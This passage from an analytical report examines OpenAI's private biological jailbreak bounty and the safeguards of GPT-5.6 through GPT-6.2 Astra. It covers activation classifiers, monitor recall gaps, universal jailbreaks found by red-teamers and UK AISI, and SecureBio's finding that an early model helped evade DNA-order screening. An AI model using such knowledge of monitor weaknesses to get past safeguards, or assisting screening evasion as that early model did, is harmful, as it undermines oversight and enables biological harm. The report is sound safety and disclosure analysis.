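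But entrants could not know that in advance, and OpenAI guaranteed payment only to the first person to succeed. In a hypothetical contest with 50 equally able entrants and a 50 percent chance that anyone wins, each entrant has a 1 percent chance of winning $25,000, which is worth $250 on average. Someone who spends 40 hours on the contest can expect to earn $6.25 an hour. A specialist who wants $100 an hour would need a 16 percent chance of winning. Doubling the prize to $50,000 lowers that to 8 percent, but it may also attract more competitors and reduce everyone's chances.

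Research on software bounties describes the same conflict of interest. Maillart and colleagues (2017) found in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* that companies want as many researchers as possible because a larger crowd brings more kinds of expertise, but each researcher then faces more competition. They also found that the chance of finding another flaw in the same program falls so quickly that higher rewards can hardly make up for it. Researchers therefore have good reason to move to newly opened programs, where the easy flaws remain.

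A bounty program can attract people even when its average payment is small. In *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (2013), Finifter and colleagues compared the Firefox and Chrome bounty programs over about three years. The two programs cost roughly the same, but Chrome paid for more than twice as many flaws. Firefox paid a flat $3,000 per flaw, while Chrome usually paid less but offered much larger rewards for exceptional reports. The researchers suggested that the chance of a large payment attracts people much as a lottery does. OpenAI offered a large prize but did not publish a scale of smaller ones.

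Many people also attack AI models for reasons other than money. Anthropic's public demonstration attracted participants before it offered any prize. Some people want to make AI safer, and some want a reputation for breaking a well-known system. The NDA makes that reputation much harder to earn, so OpenAI may need to pay more than a company that lets researchers publish after a fix.

The size of a bounty can be evidence about security. The computer scientist Stuart Schechter proposed in *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002) that a company offer a reward for new flaws and raise it until somebody reports one. As long as nobody claims the reward, finding a flaw presumably costs more than the company is offering. When somebody claims it, the company learns roughly what a flaw costs to find, and customers can compare that cost with the cost for a rival product.

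This works best when anyone can enter, payment is certain and everybody can see whether someone has claimed the reward. The GPT-5.5 contest met none of these conditions fully. If nobody claimed the $25,000, that shows at most that the researchers OpenAI accepted either failed or found the odds too poor to spend much time on it. OpenAI did not explain why it increased the reward to $50,000 or say whether anyone had won, and it was adding a newer model to the program at the same time. The increase may therefore not be an example of Schechter's rising price, in which the reward goes up because nobody has claimed the lower amount.

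OpenAI pays more for the most serious conventional security flaws than for a universal biological jailbreak. In November 2026 it raised the top reward in its security program to $172,000 for exceptional critical findings (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*), more than three times the current biological prize. A company sets a bounty at what it thinks will attract capable people, and those who can find critical security flaws have many other buyers for their skills. The biological prize can therefore be smaller despite the scale of harm that the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI has published nothing to show whether $25,000 attracted enough work, which is a stronger criticism than the difference in rewards.

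### Secrecy about methods and about outcomes

A working universal jailbreak is unusually dangerous to publish because anyone can paste a prompt into a chat window, while exploiting a software flaw often takes some skill. The danger may continue after the developer announces a fix, since patches can miss close variants. The prompt may also work on other companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) cites jailbreaks that transfer between developers' systems as a reason to improve how people report AI flaws.

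OpenAI has similar reasons for withholding details of its defenses. The account of safeguards in the GPT-5.6 system card publicly summarizes a longer internal report and omits information that might help attackers. OpenAI says such details helped its outside red-teamers look for weak points far more systematically than they could have with ordinary access.

These are reasons to keep the prompts, the questions, the answers and how the classifiers work secret. They hardly apply to how many people took part, how long they worked, the best score, whether anybody won or how long a fix took. News of a win might encourage attackers to keep trying, but OpenAI has already told them that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model. It could also delay the news until it had dealt with the attack. Publishing the results for each question would be riskier, because they could show which subjects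 the safeguards covered badly.

The NDA makes no such distinction, at least in OpenAI's public summary. Entrants who thought OpenAI had judged their work unfairly, or that a patch had failed, apparently could not say so publicly. On a plain reading, they also could not warn another developer whose model had the same weakness. OpenAI could pass on the warning itself or permit an entrant to do so, but the public terms do not commit it to either.

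Anthropic published the results of its first two contests without revealing an attack. Its draft scale for grading jailbreaks is another way to describe how serious a finding is. Anthropic wrote it for cybersecurity, though, and a biological version would need different criteria.

OpenAI also allows some outside testers to publish such information. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a weakness in an early version of a later OpenAI model. With the external classifiers turned off, that version rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous genetic material. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout. SecureBio published the report on December 2, 15 days after the model's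 release, with the dates it received access and delivered its findings. The report describes what went wrong and the retest that confirmed the fix, but not how to exploit the weakness. A bounty report could contain the same kind of information.

No one can judge whether the five questions were varied and difficult, or whether OpenAI graded the answers fairly, without seeing the secret questions and answers. OpenAI has already shared other sensitive biological material with outsiders. It withholds its scenarios for novel threats from the public but showed them to selected third parties, whose input helped it develop six new tests for its safeguards. An independent body could examine the bounty on similar terms and publish only its verdict. The public would have to trust that body, but would no longer rely solely on the company that wrote the questions, judged the answers and paid the prize.

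### The case for and against vetting

Vetting has a drawback similar to that of secrecy. It keeps hazardous answers away from strangers, but it probably also selects people who are better at this work than most would-be attackers. If many vetted experts tried hard and failed, that would be good evidence that novices would fail too, but an expert's success would not show that a novice could succeed.

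A small, screened group has fewer unusual ideas than a large crowd. Participants in Anthropic's public demonstration found a universal jailbreak when those in its invited bounty had not, though the demonstration's filter was probably less strict. Open entry can also be dangerous, since the demonstration's winners obtained detailed answers about chemical weapons. OpenAI could reduce this risk by temporarily setting its safeguards to block some harmless questions and running an open contest on those. The results would be less realistic, because the safeguards might be better or worse at blocking harmless topics than dangerous ones.

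Vetting also determines who has permission to test. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and colleagues argued that the risk of account suspensions and legal action discourages independent researchers from looking for flaws. They asked developers to protect people who do this work in good faith. In a 2025 paper, they also proposed a standard flaw report, disclosure programs with a much broader scope, and a shared system for getting reports to every developer affected. In September 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute and National Cyber Security Centre published an article on adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI safeguards.

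The GPT-5.5 bounty gave accepted researchers permission to attack the biological safeguards, which most people don't have. It did little for researchers whom OpenAI turned down, or who found a universal jailbreak after applications closed, because OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI could open a reporting channel to anyone who already has a working prompt, as Anthropic began to do in May 2025, without handing out its questions or inviting new attacks.

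## July to December 2026: a standing program and newer models

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI turned the GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing private program called the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program. It raised the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 for both GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-5.6. Smaller awards for partial success stayed at its discretion. Testing of GPT-5.5 was still due to end on July 27, after which GPT-5.6 would be the only model in scope.

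OpenAI now takes applications on a rolling basis, and people who had applied for the GPT-5.5 contest did not need to apply again. New applicants still submit their name, affiliation and experience and sign an NDA, and OpenAI still has to accept them. Previously, a researcher who found a jailbreak between contests had no bounty program to enter, because OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks.

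The July notice is less detailed than the April rules. OpenAI refers to a "predefined biosafety challenge" without saying how many questions it has, and does not repeat the conditions about Codex Desktop, a clean chat or moderation. Accepted researchers may have received fuller terms. In April OpenAI offered its prize for the first universal jailbreak that cleared every question, but in July it offered $50,000 for "a universal jailbreak." If it now pays everyone who finds a new one, entrants no longer risk working for weeks and missing the prize because someone else finished first.

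GPT-5.6 is a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI did not specify in the notice whether all three are in scope. The scope would affect how hard the contest is, because Luna lacks a new safeguard that protects the other two.

Entrants could apparently start testing GPT-5.6 at about the same time as the general public. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes a limited preview for trusted partners, which began on June 26 at the US government's request. By July 9 the models were broadly available.

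### No published result by December

Searches in December 2026 found no winner, partial award or credited fix from either the GPT-5.5 contest or the program that followed it. In July, OpenAI did not say whether anyone had cleared the five questions.

OpenAI doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 as well as GPT-5.6, which weakly suggests that nobody had won the only full prize by then. The increase would have made little sense otherwise, though OpenAI may have decided to pay for further jailbreaks. It is also no evidence about the last 18 days of testing.

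OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, and searches also found no public notice adding either model to the program's scope. Both may still be covered, because in July OpenAI described the program as covering its frontier models from GPT-5.6 onward and promised to tell accepted researchers about later changes. They may therefore have been attacking the newer models for months.

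The system cards don't supply the missing information. OpenAI did not cite the bounty when it explained GPT-5.6's biological safeguards and the attempts to break them, or in the equivalent part of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces passages on biology from the next card, and they don't mention a bounty. A standing program also has no closing date that might prompt OpenAI to report what happened.

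### Watching the model while it writes

GPT-5.6 kept the earlier trained refusals, topical classifier and safety reasoner. OpenAI added activation classifiers to Sol and Terra. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each piece of text, and they carry information about what the model is working on. An activation classifier looks for patterns in those numbers that suggest the model is about to produce harmful content.

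When the classifier finds such a pattern, the system stops sending the answer to the user while a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. The system blocks the rest of the answer if it is and resumes sending it otherwise. OpenAI trains and tunes a separate classifier for each model because activation patterns differ between models. It uses the pause for what it calls higher-risk use cases, which it doesn't list.

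The pause should reduce a problem OpenAI acknowledged in ChatGPT agent, where forbidden information could appear briefly on the screen before the checks caught it. It also makes April's undefined condition about not "prompting moderation" harder to interpret, because an answer that pauses and then continues has triggered a check and passed it.

OpenAI also uses activations in the first screening step. Sol and Terra have two topical classifiers, one that reads activations and an updated version of the older kind. If either flags a conversation, it goes to the safety reasoner, so a biology conversation now skips the reasoner only if both miss it. More harmless conversations probably go to the slower model as a result.

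Activation classifiers should help because an attacker chooses the words of a prompt but has much less control over the model's internal representation of the subject, which the model needs to give a useful answer. Anthropic's newer safeguards use a probe for similar reasons. But OpenAI has published figures only for its monitoring system as a whole, so outsiders can't tell how much the activation classifiers contribute.

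### The monitor's 94.8 percent recall

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the monitor's overall recall in biology was 94.8 percent. Recall is the share of the content a monitor should flag that it does flag. It was 87.7 percent on prompts and 89.7 percent on the model's answers.

The overall figure is higher than the other two, presumably because the system can catch a conversation from either the prompt or the answer. If the two checks failed independently, both would miss only 1.3 percent of dangerous conversations (0.123 × 0.103). The monitor actually missed 5.2 percent, about four times as many. This suggests that conversations that get past one check tend to get past the other.

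OpenAI built the test from borderline or plausibly dangerous conversations in real traffic, cases its investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behavior it had not seen in use. Specialists checked the examples. This makes the test demanding, but the examples are fixed, while an attacker can keep changing a prompt until it gets past the monitor, as 5.2 percent of the test examples did. Recall also doesn't account for false alarms, since a monitor that flagged every conversation would have perfect recall.

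The 94.8 percent figure is also not evidence that monitoring had improved since April. OpenAI found the reasoning monitor's performance comparable to GPT-5.5's in offline tests, and it said the same for GPT-6 Astra in September. The figures it published for GPT-5 in 2025 came from different test sets.

In separate early testing, red-teamers attempted six tasks that stand in for developing novel biological threats, the more advanced threats that OpenAI associates with its Critical threshold. The safeguards caught 93.5 percent of their key prompts. OpenAI says it is still expanding the scenarios and prompts.

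### Refusals in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

GPT-5.6's own refusals were slightly worse than GPT-5.5's. The table shows the share of responses that met OpenAI's standard when OpenAI tested the models without the monitor.

| Type of biology request | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe: safe response | 95.8% | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Dual-use: safe response | 92.6% | 91.1% | 97.0% |
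| Harmless: no needless refusal | 91.7% | 98.9% | 97.8% |

OpenAI calls the change from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 a slight safety regression. Unsafe responses to severe requests rose from 4.2 to 5.7 percent, an increase of about a third. OpenAI does not give the number of prompts, so some of this increase could be chance. A difference of that size would not be unusual with 500 prompts. The improvement on harmless requests is much larger, with wrongful refusals falling from about one in 12 for GPT-5.5 to about one in 90 for Sol.

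This clearly benefited legitimate biologists. For the bounty, it meant that the trained refusals were probably no harder to get past than before, and that the monitor still had to provide most of the resistance.

SecureBio used BioTIER, a set of harmless, dual-use and high-risk biology prompts, to test how the layers worked together. Sol refused 66 percent of the high-risk prompts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, while the best models refused over 90 percent by combining trained refusals with other safeguards. Sol responded correctly to 99 percent of the harmless prompts.

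The 66 percent figure and the 94.8 percent recall are measured against different standards. SecureBio chose which BioTIER prompts a model should refuse, whereas OpenAI measures its monitor against its own policy, which may allow some of them. SecureBio also noted that the answers it did not count as refusals varied considerably in risk. The result therefore shows that an outside biosecurity group would have had GPT-5.6 refuse more than OpenAI did, but not that a third of dangerous requests succeeded without a jailbreak.

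GPT-6 Astra was stricter. OpenAI reports that with its safeguards on, it refused 82.9 percent of the BioTIER requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal and allowed 95.3 percent of the harmless ones. In the table, too, it was much safer than Sol but needlessly refused slightly more often. These scores may change. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' results vary from one day to the next as developers adjust their safeguards.

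OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests in high-risk situations, such as when a user has been flagged as potentially dangerous. A bounty entrant flagged for repeated attempts could face a more cautious model than an ordinary customer would, unless OpenAI exempts entrants. If GPT-6 Astra is now in the program, the $50,000 reward probably attracts less work than it would have for GPT-5.6, since the newer model appears harder to jailbreak.

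### The search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6

Before launch, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years of work for one Nvidia A100 chip. OpenAI then tried the jailbreaks on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps, to see whether the jailbreaks kept working and whether they made the model less capable.

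The best attack solved 10 percent of the tasks with the safeguards running, and none after OpenAI strengthened them. This is evidence that OpenAI fixed that attack on cybersecurity tasks, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would succeed, and OpenAI published no equivalent figure for biology. Someone using the model to break into computers also has to keep the jailbreak working through a very long session, whereas the GPT-5.5 bounty required only five answers.

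Four private red-teaming organizations began their own attacks on June 3 and continued for more than a month. They used a connection that behaved like the product but also showed the safety reasoner's written reasoning and how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Several had worked with OpenAI on earlier launches and knew its policies well. The organizations had separate grading criteria for biological and cybersecurity risks.

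OpenAI says it dealt with all of their findings before launch, but does not report how many there were, how serious they were or how many concerned biology. Their work therefore tells us little about how difficult the biological bounty was, even though they attacked the same safeguards with far more information than an entrant would normally have.

UK AISI had similar access, and its results were worse for OpenAI. In every round of testing, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some kept working throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing attacks, and appeared to leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each one. The institute still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks.

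The automated result, a success rate of 0 percent for one repaired attack, doesn't rule out a skilled team finding another the same day. OpenAI does not report whether UK AISI attacked GPT-5.6's biological safeguards in those rounds, and the cybersecurity results can't substitute for that test.

The two domains do share a monitor design, so a weakness in one could matter in the other. On OpenAI's test sets, however, the monitor missed 19.4 percent of the cybersecurity content it should have caught (an overall recall of 80.6 percent), compared with 5.2 percent of the biology content. The sets may not be equally difficult, and the policies differ, but the gap is a reason to expect cybersecurity jailbreaks to be easier to find.

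For GPT-6 Astra, four private organizations again attacked the safeguards and found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do things the policy forbids without making it much less capable. OpenAI explains how it measured this for cybersecurity but not for biology. Even so, the result is stronger than the one for GPT-5.6, where OpenAI reported only that it had fixed whatever the testers found.

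### SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, as it had its predecessors. It also found that the model and its smaller sibling had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and it adjusted how they refuse high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly but described the problem as only partly mitigated.

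SecureBio's December assessment of the model is the most detailed public account of a biological safeguard failing a test and OpenAI repairing it. SecureBio found that, with the biological classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1 percent of requests for help evading the checks DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

Earlier OpenAI models that SecureBio tested the same way had refused all of them. In some runs, GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio considered this less directly risky, but warned that a user might be able to apply the same help to something harmful.

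SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, four days after getting access. On November 6 it received an updated version, which refused every request. The classifiers had blocked the requests all along in the three versions with full production safeguards.

A bounty on the finished product would probably have missed this fault. The classifiers would have blocked an entrant who tried the same task every time, so the entrant couldn't have known that the model behind them would have helped. SecureBio says the weakness still mattered because someone could get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and because OpenAI can switch them off for trusted organizations. The fix restored refusals on one test that OpenAI knew about. It does not by itself show that the model would refuse related requests, or that its refusals would survive a determined attempt to break them.

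The model that these safeguards protect has also improved in virology since April. With the classifiers off, and excluding questions it refused, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61 percent on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, compared with 52 percent for GPT-5.5. It scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra in virology, but lower in molecular biology methods and highly specialized knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step up in biological capability.

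OpenAI commissioned other tests that bear on the Critical threshold. It invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of the model without safeguards, as an adversary with little specialized knowledge might when looking for dangerous ideas. According to the passages Turner quotes, the experts judged the model weak at combining known biology into new threats. OpenAI published this conclusion but kept the details within the testing group. In another test, Sequitur Research had the model plan and run several weeks of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, and OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be concerning.

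### Paying for other kinds of scrutiny

OpenAI raised its rewards for conventional security flaws in early November 2026. *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr* (Schock, 2026) reports that researchers can now earn up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT or Codex, and up to $100,000 for an exceptional one. Bonuses for report quality, loyalty and time-limited campaigns bring the maximum to about $172,000. The security program's maximum was already $100,000 in March, so the increase in the maximum appears to come from the bonuses.

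The loyalty scheme has five levels, and the campaigns pay extra for flaws in new features. OpenAI also agreed to pay the difference to anyone who had reported a flaw in the previous 30 days. These terms give researchers reasons to return, while the biological program's public terms offer one large reward and unspecified smaller ones. Searches found no matching increase in the biological prize.

In the same week, OpenAI announced a security sprint with an outside firm, Cathedral. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside OpenAI's staff and use OpenAI's models to attack the defenses of the company's systems. Ticong (2026) reported the sprint and the larger rewards together in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*. The sprint gives a few chosen people close access, similar to the access OpenAI had given the teams that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards.
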